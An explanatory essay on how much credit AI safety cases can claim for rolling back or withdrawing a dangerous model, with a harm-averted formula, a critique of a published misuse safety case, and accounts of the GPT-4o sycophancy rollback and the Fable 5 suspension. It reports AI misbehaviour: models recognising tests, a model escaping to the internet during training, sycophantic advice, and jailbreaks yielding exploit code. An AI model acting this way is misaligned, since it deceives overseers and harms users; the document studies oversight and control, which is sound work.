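# What evidence justifies counting rollback as risk reduction in an AI safety case

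## Safety cases, rollback and what it means to count it

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the format. Such a company can offer rollback as a safeguard, meaning that if a released model turns out to be dangerous, staff will replace it with an earlier one. Whether the company can then claim a lower risk depends on how fast someone would notice the danger, how fast staff could remove the model, whether they have ever practised removing it, and which copies the removal would reach.

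### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, sometimes as a number. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims and sub-claims that, if all true, establish that the system meets the objectives. Evidence such as test results supports the claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds.

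Buhl and colleagues sketch a short example of a safety case, without claiming that a case built this way would be sound. Its objective is to keep the chance that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The main claim is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks the capability. Each sub-claim states that the model falls short of a particular dangerous capability. The evidence includes evaluation results, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a record of how experts chose the danger thresholds. The case covers a model that anyone with a free account can reach through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. It expires once better prompting, better tooling or further training has used up a margin that the developer set in advance.

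Two rules for safety cases bear directly on rollback. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The argument must also be about outcomes, so a checklist of good practices is not a safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases in the UK to 1965, in the nuclear industry. At that time, companies in many dangerous industries demonstrated that their plants were safe by showing that they had followed the design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, and safety cases spread as the alternative.

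The lack of settled rules gave AI developers another reason to borrow the format. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in 2024 that the field moves fast and developers approach safety differently, so each could build a case suited to its own model and deployment. The institute took its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. It also pointed out that arguing a model lacks a dangerous capability works only while that remains true. Once a developer can no longer show that a model is too weak to do serious harm, the case has to rest on something else, such as safeguards, and the developer is likely to list rollback among them.

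Safety cases for frontier AI are not yet a mature discipline. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for AISI in February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said that researchers could not yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them in September 2026 as an "aspirational north star", though by November the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes it had introduced. Critics of safety cases in older industries have long complained that they give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. They also criticize much of the AI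 work for treating the case as a justification for release, when safety engineers maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired. This second criticism matters for rollback because rollback is used only after release.

### Rollback and its neighbours

Rollback means replacing a deployed model or configuration with an earlier one. Withdrawal is broader and means ending access to a model, whether or not an earlier one takes its place. People also speak of a "recall", by analogy with cars or medicines, but a manufacturer that recalls a product tries to get back units it has already handed over, which an AI company does not do when it switches off its own servers.

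*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most useful early attempt to sort out these options. It adapts the incident-response practices of cybersecurity teams to AI models and groups the available responses into five kinds.

| Deployment correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking individuals or groups; keeping service only for an approved list |
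| Access frequency limits | Capping prompts or calls per hour, or the number of end users |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs; shortening the text a model can process at once; ending customers' ability to retrain it |
| Use case restrictions | Prohibiting high-stakes uses; cutting off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; cutting power to the machines that host it; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review |

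This scheme has no separate row for rollback. O'Brien and colleagues mention it under market removal, where they note that a developer may have to pull previous versions too if it is unclear whether reverting to one of them would solve the problem. One of their invented scenarios shows how that could happen. The weights of a rival model leak, and users use it to devise prompts that get past another company's filters. The company cuts off everyone, including customers it had vetted, because attackers might hack into the vetted accounts. An older model behind the same filters might well have been just as exposed, in which case swapping it in would have achieved very little.

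The narrower corrections are less disruptive. Capping prompts per hour inconveniences customers, whereas shutting a model down may break products that other firms have built on it. All five kinds of correction require the developer to control access. O'Brien and colleagues say their restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are openly available, because nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

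### Capability and credit

Credit is the amount by which a safety case lowers its risk estimate because of a given measure. Suppose a developer estimates, before counting rollback, that its model has a four in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 deaths. Without credit for rollback, the developer may not release the model under the threshold in the sketch above. If the developer can show that rollback would prevent more than three quarters of those events, the estimate drops below one in ten million and it may release the model.

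To have a rollback capability, a company needs only to keep an earlier model ready to serve, write down who can order the switch, and warn customers that it may happen. O'Brien and colleagues recommend much of this, and it is hard to think of a reason against it. But these are facts about the company's preparations, which fall on the checklist side of the line that Buhl and colleagues draw. Since reviewers presume danger until they have evidence to the contrary, an unproven rollback capability initially gets no credit.

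In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of hypothetical safety cases for future models that might try to deceive their developers. One relies on monitoring the model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception or harmful plans. The most worrying patterns end the session immediately. If the patterns appear "more than a handful of times" in deployment, the developers "discontinue the model and roll back to a weaker model". This measure has a trigger and an action, but no deadline and no estimate of the harm that could occur before the trigger is reached. A reviewer could approve of it and still have no basis for lowering the risk estimate. Anthropic calls the sketches preliminary and judges that none of them fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

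To turn the capability into credit, a developer has to establish three claims.

- **Someone will notice the problem.** This has to hold for the hazard in question. A company that reliably spots outages may be poor at spotting a user who is patiently extracting weapons advice.
- **Staff will withdraw the model in time.** "In time" compares two speeds, that of the response and that of the harm. A developer who reports only how fast its own staff can act has supplied half of the comparison.
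- **The withdrawal will reach the places where the harm arises.** The harm may come through a cloud reseller, a device or a downloaded copy that the company's own switch does not touch. The replacement also has to be free of the fault.

Rollback prevents an event only if all three claims hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the developer in the example is 90 per cent sure that someone would notice, 90 per cent sure that staff would then act in time, and 90 per cent sure that the action would then reach the source. The combined chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. That leaves a risk of 1.08 in ten million, so the model fails the threshold. Without strong evidence, 90 per cent would be generous for any one of the claims.

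### The response-time sequence

The claim about timing covers three stages. Detection runs from the start of the hazardous condition until someone able to act recognises it. Decision runs from that recognition to the order to withdraw the model. Execution runs from the order until no covered surface still serves the model. A surface is any channel through which people can use the model. Suppose, for example, that a faulty update leaves a model answering requests it used to refuse.

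| Moment | Clock | Stage that ends here | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update goes live | Monday 09:00 | | |
| An engineer recognises the problem | Wednesday 09:00 | Detection | 48 hours |
| A manager orders the rollback | Wednesday 13:00 | Decision | 4 hours |
| The last covered surface stops serving the model | Wednesday 19:00 | Execution | 6 hours |

The response time is 58 hours, of which withdrawal (decision plus execution) takes 10. If engineers rebuilt the switch to work in a minute, the response time would still be about 52 hours.

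Execution is the easiest stage to measure, so impressive figures for it need careful interpretation. The Insider reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, that OpenAI's Control Room halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This is useful evidence, but it covers the company's research workloads, not its customer products, and excludes the time taken to detect a problem and decide to intervene. Business Today, in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, gives one example of detection from September. Monitoring software flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reading the alert three minutes later. On the definition used here, detection was still under way when the software raised the flag, because no one able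 to act had yet recognised the problem.

Developers can partly control decision time. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that under the training guidelines OpenAI issued in September 2026, an urgent alert should reach an on-call person and be able to pause the run automatically. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the pause follows if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set period. This rule keeps an unread alert from prolonging the danger indefinitely.

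It is much harder to apply to a public product. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and pausing a training run does not interrupt any customer's service. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used model could cause serious economic harm or even deaths in some industries. Managers who know this will hesitate, which adds to the response time. A safety case can allow for this delay by stating a grace period, the time allowed between recognising that risk is rising and correcting the deployment.

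### Why the question matters for general-purpose models

Safety engineers normally begin by listing hazards, then assess and control each one. That works tolerably well for a machine with a fixed job, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release will miss some of the risks. The model has too many possible uses to test them all. Some dangers appear only when it interacts with other systems, or with malicious users who have ideas the testers did not. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Models can also become more capable after release, as people find better ways to prompt them and connect them to tools.

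Rollback can address a hazard missing from the safety case only if someone notices the problem. Staff can remove a model without understanding what went wrong with it, and they switch it off in the same way whether it has been leaking private data or helping someone design a pathogen. Detection does depend on the cause, because a monitor has to look for something in particular. The people who design the alarms are often the same people who failed to foresee the hazard when they designed the tests, or at least they work from the same list of threats.

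*Deployment corrections* describes another scenario of this kind. A company relaxes a limit on how many prompts its customers may send, which makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time. Political operatives use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of the campaign from investigative journalists when it is already under way. It has a plan for this kind of event and carries it out competently, restoring the limit for nearly everyone.

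A safety case can also count the same measure more than once. If a developer lists rollback as a safeguard against cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, all three entries depend on the same switch and the same people. If the switch fails, all three estimates are wrong. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its layered protections describes layers that prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff so that they can intervene. Rollback limits consequences, but it depends on the alerts, since nobody orders a rollback without one. A safety case that multiplies the failure probabilities of the two layers as though they were independent will understate the risk.

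## A model of how much harm withdrawal can avert

The earlier example, which multiplied three chances of 90 per cent, assumed that a withdrawal either comes in time or does not. A real withdrawal usually comes after some of the harm has happened and before the rest. To claim credit for it, a developer has to estimate how much of the harm would not yet have happened when the model goes offline. A short formula gives this estimate and also helps in judging safety cases that rely on a deadline for correcting a deployment.

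### The formula

Suppose a deployed model becomes dangerous and nobody steps in. Let H(t) be the harm done by time t, counting from the start of the hazardous condition. The harm eventually stops at some time L, perhaps because software vendors fix the flaw that attackers were using the model to exploit. The total harm is then H(L).

Suppose the developer withdraws the model at time T, which includes the time needed for detection, decision and execution. If the response would take longer than L, we set T equal to L, because no harm is left to prevent by then. Withdrawal prevents only the harm that would have occurred after T, which is H(L) − H(T), or a fraction 1 − H(T)/H(L) of the total.

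Two things shrink this share. A withdrawal reaches only some surfaces, so the developer multiplies by the coverage, c, which is the share of the possible harm that arises on surfaces the withdrawal reaches. The withdrawal may also fail altogether, so the developer multiplies by q, the probability that it works. Finally, T differs from one incident to the next, so the developer averages over the values it might take. The symbol E stands for that average:

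**Share of harm averted = q × c × E[1 − H(T)/H(L)]**

Many safety cases set a limit on the probability of a single catastrophe instead of on a running total of harm. The formula still works if H(t) stands for the chance that the catastrophe has happened by time t.

H has to count harm from the moment when withdrawal could no longer prevent it, which may be long before anyone gets hurt. If someone extracts instructions for making a pathogen in the first week and uses them in the twentieth, withdrawing the model in the second week would not stop them, so H has to include that harm from the first week.

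The formula also makes four assumptions:

- q, c and T are independent of one another and of how severe the incident is.
- The replacement model is harmless, and so is the switch itself.
- Harm builds up in the same pattern on every surface.
- People who lose access do not simply move to another channel or another company's model.

### A worked example

If a fault would do steady harm for 30 days, and staff need 4 days to notice it and withdraw the model, then 4/30 of the harm, or about 13 per cent, happens before withdrawal. If withdrawal works nine times in ten and reaches surfaces that account for 80 per cent of the harm, it averts on average 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 4/30), or about 62 per cent, of the total. That leaves 38 per cent of the original risk, a 2.7-fold reduction.

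| Harm pattern | Response time | q | c | Share averted | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady over 30 days | 4 days | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% | 2.7-fold |
| Steady over 30 days | Instant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 3.6-fold |
| Steady over 30 days | 4 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% | 3.4-fold |
| Half in the first hour, the rest steady | 4 days | 0.9 | 0.8 | 31% | 1.5-fold |

Even an instant withdrawal averts only 72 per cent of the harm, because a faster response cannot raise the share averted above q × c. Raising coverage from 80 to 90 per cent averts nearly as much additional harm as cutting the response time from four days to zero. An engineering team that spends a year making withdrawal faster might well have averted more harm by raising coverage instead.

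The ceiling matters for the developer in the earlier example, who could release the model only if rollback averted more than three quarters of the catastrophes. With q at 0.9 and c at 0.8, the risk would be 1.12 in ten million with an instant withdrawal, just above the limit, and about 1.5 in ten million with the four-day response.

The last row of the table describes a fault that does half its damage in the first hour. Rollback gets half as much credit here, although the staff, switch and coverage are unchanged.

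### When the assumptions fail

The independence assumption is the most convenient of the four and the easiest to violate. Suppose two kinds of incident are equally common. Staff deal with the minor kind in one day and with the serious kind, which does nine times as much harm, in seven. The average response time is still four days, but nine tenths of the harm comes from incidents that last a week, so the share averted drops from 62 to 57 per cent. Quiet, serious misuse may well take longer to notice than an obvious fault, so a developer should expect the model to overstate the share averted in this way.

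Increasing coverage can also slow withdrawal, because the added surfaces may take longer to shut off. Suppose 40 per cent of the harm comes from the developer's own app, which can be shut off in one day, another 40 per cent comes through a cloud reseller that takes ten days, and the rest comes from copies no one can withdraw. Combining the one-day figure with 80 per cent coverage would suggest that withdrawal averts 70 per cent of the harm, but calculating each surface separately gives 59 per cent. Applying the reseller's ten days to both surfaces gives 48 per cent, which errs on the safe side.

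Some dependence is harmless. For example, multiplying the averages slightly understates the credit for rollback if the incidents that staff spot fastest are also the ones they fix most reliably.

If the replacement model is half as dangerous as the one it replaces, the credit for withdrawal halves, from 62 per cent to 31. The credit also falls if users switch to a rival's model, which breaks the fourth assumption. Google's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats a deployment as less likely to add risk if another company's model has the same dangerous capability and weaker protections. By the same logic, withdrawing a model while such a rival is on the market averts less harm. A developer who uses this argument to support a release ought to apply it when claiming credit for a withdrawal.

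### A simpler scoring system

Companies do already score some of these quantities. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the method used at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which rates each hazard on a scale from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Each term takes one of a few fixed values. Duration scores 2 for a permanent hazard and 0.5 for a transient one, and onset scores 2 if it is instantaneous and 0.5 if it is gradual. Simkin and colleagues list model rollback and regular safety drills among the ways to lower duration.

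Suppose rollback turns a permanent hazard into a transient one. If the onset is gradual, duration plus onset falls from 2.5 to 1, and the risk score falls by 60 per cent. If the onset is instantaneous, the sum falls from 4 to 2.5, and the score still falls by more than a third. The system rightly gives rollback more credit for slow hazards, but it also gives substantial credit where all the harm may be over before anyone responds, where the formula above would give none. Simkin and colleagues intend the scores mainly for comparing risks across models, and say that the exact size of any one risk offers little insight, so the scores are not enough for a safety case with a numerical threshold.

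### Why an average response time misleads

Reporting the average response time is acceptable only when harm accumulates at a steady rate. Many harms accelerate, for example because criminals share a working technique and more of them start using it.

Suppose harm grows as the square of time over 30 days, so that H(t)/H(L) = (t/30)². Suppose also that staff respond in one day nine times out of ten, but once in ten something goes badly wrong and they take 31 days, by which time all the harm has occurred. The average response time is 4 days, when only 1.8 per cent of the harm has occurred, so a developer who put the average into the formula would conclude that timing was hardly a problem.

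The expected share is much higher, at about 10 per cent. Nine times in ten, 1/900 of the harm occurs before the withdrawal, and one time in ten, T reaches its cap of 30 days and all of the harm occurs before it, which gives 0.9 × 1/900 + 0.1 × 1. With perfect coverage and reliability, the developer would claim a 56-fold reduction in risk when the true reduction was about tenfold. With q at 0.9 and c at 0.8, the error is smaller because coverage and reliability already limit the credit. The developer would claim that withdrawal averts 71 per cent of the harm when it averts 65 per cent.

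The average response time understates expected harm whenever harm speeds up, because a late response then adds more harm than an equally early one prevents. When harm comes mostly at the start, the average overstates it. Both follow from Jensen's inequality. In the example, 99 per cent of the expected harm before withdrawal comes from the one response in ten that is slow. Cutting the usual response from a day to an hour would barely reduce that harm, while making slow responses half as common would nearly halve it.

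Engineers who keep large websites running are familiar with long tails of this kind. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post about "mean time to resolve", explains that if most of an organisation's downtime comes from a few long incidents, its resolution times probably follow a power law. Extreme values in such a distribution are rare but common enough to dominate the total, so a sample's average can be a poor guide to the true average. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, used simulations and statistical analysis to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, plot incident durations at three companies (798, 350 and 2,186 incidents) over a short and a long time frame to show the tail.

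These figures describe outages, which are usually easier to notice than misuse. For AI services, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automatic monitoring caught about 74 per cent of them. About 28 per cent needed an urgent code fix, while staff dealt with many of the others by rerouting traffic or adding capacity. That looks more like a mixture of easy and hard cases than a spread around one typical value.

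A short record of response times can include no slow responses. If one response in ten takes a month and the rest take a day, a developer with five responses on file has a 59 per cent chance of never having seen a slow one, in which case its average will be exactly one day. After ten responses the chance is still 35 per cent. Rehearsals can supply measured values for q and T, but they tend to be few, so they have the same problem. A reviewer needs the whole list of response times, plus some allowance for a slow response that may not have happened yet.

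### A safety case built on a one-month deadline

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that depends on this kind of timing. Its hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities and bans accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round the safeguards, and patches known ones every 24 hours.

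The developer estimates annual risk as a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards lower the risk by making people spend more time. If a novice needs ten weeks to get the required help without safeguards, and evading them takes another five, the novice's chance of success in week 15 is what it would otherwise have been in week 10. To measure this delay, the developer pays a red team to try to break the safeguards. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds, which must stay below a threshold.

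Safeguards may become less effective after release, because far more people are looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore follows three policies. It tests the assistant and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. During deployment, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

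The safety case's argument from these policies depends on two claims. Claim C2.1 is that developers will correct the deployment within one month of identifying the danger. Claim C2.2.4 is that the risk model gives an upper limit on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If that limit is below the threshold and the developer always acts within the month, the risk never crosses the threshold.

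To support C2.2.4, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. The program draws random starting dates for a number of misuse attempts. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, meaning a method that gets any dangerous request answered as if there were no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and move faster from then on. For each day, the program adds up the chances of success and converts the total into an annual rate of harm. Over many runs, risk climbs after the jailbreak and eventually levels off. In the published example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month grace period is short enough.

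This improves on a bare promise to roll back because it compares the speed of the response with the speed of the harm and derives the time available from an explicit account of how the harm would happen.

### Testing the argument

The formula's inputs make it easier to see which parts of the safety case have support.

| Input | What the example safety case assumes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| How fast harm builds up (H) | Risk takes three months to cross the threshold | A simulation with example settings |
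| Detection time | No stated limit; about two months to spare | Continuous red-teaming |
| Decision and execution time | One month | The written policies |
| Reliability (q) | The correction works | The written policies |
| Coverage (c) | All access runs through the developer's API | A limit on the scope of the case |

The month allowed for the correction starts when the developer identifies the danger. With three months before the threshold, that leaves about two for noticing the danger. The safety case relies on the red team being at least as good as the attackers, and none of its claims limits how long noticing may take. If the red team found every jailbreak as soon as novices did, the delay would be close to zero. A jailbreak that a small group keeps to itself might go unnoticed for longer, and only measurements of how long real problems go unnoticed can show whether two months is more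 than enough.

The wording of C2.1 also varies. In the summary, the month starts when the developer identifies risk "increasing towards the threshold". In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies "risk above the threshold", so staff who recognise the danger as the risk crosses the threshold at three months would finish mitigating it at four, leaving the risk too high for a month. In a footnote, the month covers both noticing the danger and mitigating it. That third reading would be the safest, but the developer would have to show that it can do both within a month.

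Recognition is open to dispute. When Anthropic proposed a way to grade jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, it noted that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Staff could sincerely regard a serious jailbreak as minor for weeks, and the month would not start during that time.

The weakest part of the case is the evidence for C2.1, the claim that the developer will act in time. The case cites the three policies, so the evidence for this claim is the developer's own promise to correct dangerous deployments within a month. Other claims get more support. For example, the case supports the claim that the red team is as capable as real attackers by citing how the developer recruits and pays its members. Clymer and colleagues recommend in a footnote that developers practise their response before release, but C2.1 does not depend on the results. AISI's *Making safeguard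 evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, gives no deadline and says only that the developer could modify the deployment "in a timely manner".

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It calls for exercises, tested playbooks and tools that can automatically return a system to a known-safe version. If that description is accurate, few developers could yet offer a tested figure to replace the month.

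Clymer and colleagues also expect the developer to spend much of the month on other measures, such as trying to improve the safeguards or coordinating with stakeholders, and to restrict access only if the estimated risk stays high. That is sensible, but it means a reviewer should not assume that a withdrawal will come before day 30.

The long tail is a problem here too. Suppose a developer reports that its corrections take four weeks on average, which seems to satisfy C2.1. Nine in ten might take one week and the tenth 31 weeks, or about seven months. That correction alone would take far longer than the three months in the simulation. The developer needs to know how often detection and correction together would take longer than three months, which the average doesn't show.

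Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, a stand-in for whatever period a real developer could justify. The three months come from example settings in what they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Both numbers are therefore placeholders, and a developer who copied them into a real safety case would have shown nothing about its own model. Replacing them will be hard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine such risk models, recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions for now.

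The simulation's assumptions vary in how cautious they are. It assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant helps attackers as much as it would with no safeguards, which is the worst case. It also assumes that a person's progress depends only on how far they have already got and on the assistant available to them. Its third assumption, that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start, is doubtful. News of a working jailbreak could prompt more people to try, and in the risk formula twice as many attempts means twice the risk. Risk could then reach the threshold well before three months. The safety case supports all three assumptions with expert assessment.

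The published pseudo-code also contains no withdrawal. The jailbroken assistant stays available while the risk rises and levels off, so the simulation shows how long the developer has before the risk reaches the threshold, but not what happens after the developer acts. Under the simulation's assumptions, people would keep the progress they made with the assistant's help. Someone who was nearly finished when the developer cut off access could still succeed, so some of the added risk would outlast the withdrawal. A small change to the program, adding a date after which everyone continues unaided, would show whether a month is short enough.

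Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not work for faster threats. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would be too slow. They leave such cases as an open question.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Work published in 2026 has begun to challenge this kind of argument by drawing on older industries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the misuse example among its references. Feakins and colleagues are more critical, though they address AI safety cases in general and often an earlier paper led by Clymer. They complain that AI safety cases serve mainly to justify a release, and support this by comparing AI models with aircraft engines. Engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds at them are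 only one part of the safety argument.

This objection applies only partly to the misuse example, because the developer keeps testing after release and commits to acting on the results. But the example barely covers training choices that might have reduced the model's dangerous knowledge. Clymer and colleagues discuss such methods in an appendix, including removing harmful material from the training data, but the safety case does not rely on them.

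Feakins and colleagues also criticise a different AI safety case, about cyberattacks, for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument connecting them. C2.1 has the same gap. It would need an argument for why a written policy makes a one-month correction likely. That argument could start from how long staff took in rehearsals, allow for slow cases that a few rehearsals would miss, and account for managers who hesitate when customers depend on the model.

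## What real withdrawals of AI models show about speed

The one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' example rests on the developer's own promise. Real developers have taken models and updates offline several times, and the dates they published are the closest thing to evidence of whether such promises are realistic. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016, and Meta ended the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Since 2025, published accounts have become detailed enough to divide the response roughly into detection, decision and execution.

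### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the dates. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

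Detection therefore took two to three days and execution about one. The decision time is less certain because OpenAI did not give the hour when it recognized the problem, but it was probably a day or less for the rollback and shorter still for the change to the prompt. About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the last users losing it.

OpenAI attributed the 24 hours to managing stability and avoiding new problems across the deployment. It gave no further detail, but the scale of the service may explain the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. To replace a model for that many people, staff have to load the old version onto enough machines to carry the traffic, and they would normally move users across in stages so that a mistake doesn't affect everyone at once. Keeping a second set of machines ready would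 make the switch faster, but it is expensive.

The prompt change makes it hard to tell how much harm the rollback removed. OpenAI said the change was meant to mitigate much of the harm but published no measurement. Suppose it removed 60 per cent of the harm from Sunday night onwards. The rollback would then have removed only the remaining 40 per cent, and only from Tuesday. A developer who credited each measure with the whole improvement in a safety case would count most of it twice.

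OpenAI also had a warning before the launch. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests that could block a release measured it. Some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched despite the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. The five days don't include this period because the hazard began only when the update reached the public. A reviewer should still ask about it, since managers who discount a vague warning before a launch may well do the same afterwards.

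A less visible fault could also take longer than two to three days to detect, since this one showed up in ordinary conversations and users were posting screenshots of it.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

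The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Several sources together give an unusually precise timeline for the Friday evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time the order arrived. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copies the company's status notice, and a longer list from IsDown (2026) gives the notice's time zone. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) copies a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The most useful evidence comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting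 about once a minute until it stopped answering.

| US Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 17:21 | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 20:50 | Its status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 21:01 | Willison can still use Fable 5 in two Anthropic products | 3 h 40 min |
| 21:26 | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
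| 21:57 | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time | 4 h 36 min |
| 21:59 | The script receives an error | 4 h 38 min |

Execution took 4 hours 38 minutes for Willison's account on Anthropic's API. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page 69 minutes before his access ended, so treating that notice as the end point would have understated execution time by about a quarter.

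The earlier stages are much less clear. People could get past the safeguards in this way from the day of release, but nobody has published when Amazon's researchers found out how. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday. The order followed 17 to 41 hours later, depending on what time he did so.

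The parties disagree about what happened in those hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan does not say when the 90 minutes began. If they began when the letter arrived, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours.

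Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied with the order by cutting off everyone. The narrower corrections that O'Brien and colleagues recommend work only if the developer can tell users apart, and it has to build the means to do that before an emergency.

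The withdrawal affected other companies' products unevenly. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding assistant the same day. On GitLab, another platform for software developers, people who selected the model got errors until staff removed it from the menu (GitLab, *Duo*, 2026). The note-taking company Notion switched its customers' custom agents to an older Claude model, Opus 4.8 (Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). Netlify, which hosts websites, did not tell customers that requests were failing until 04:25 Eastern time, more than six hours after Willison's cut-off (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). GitLab and Netlify were slow to respond, but requests to the model had already stopped working. AWS was different because Anthropic had to ask it to revoke access. Its notice gives the time of the announcement but not when its service stopped answering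 requests.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working on AWS again on 1 July. Over those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic removed the model in one evening but took over two weeks to restore it with a fix, though it spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with the government.

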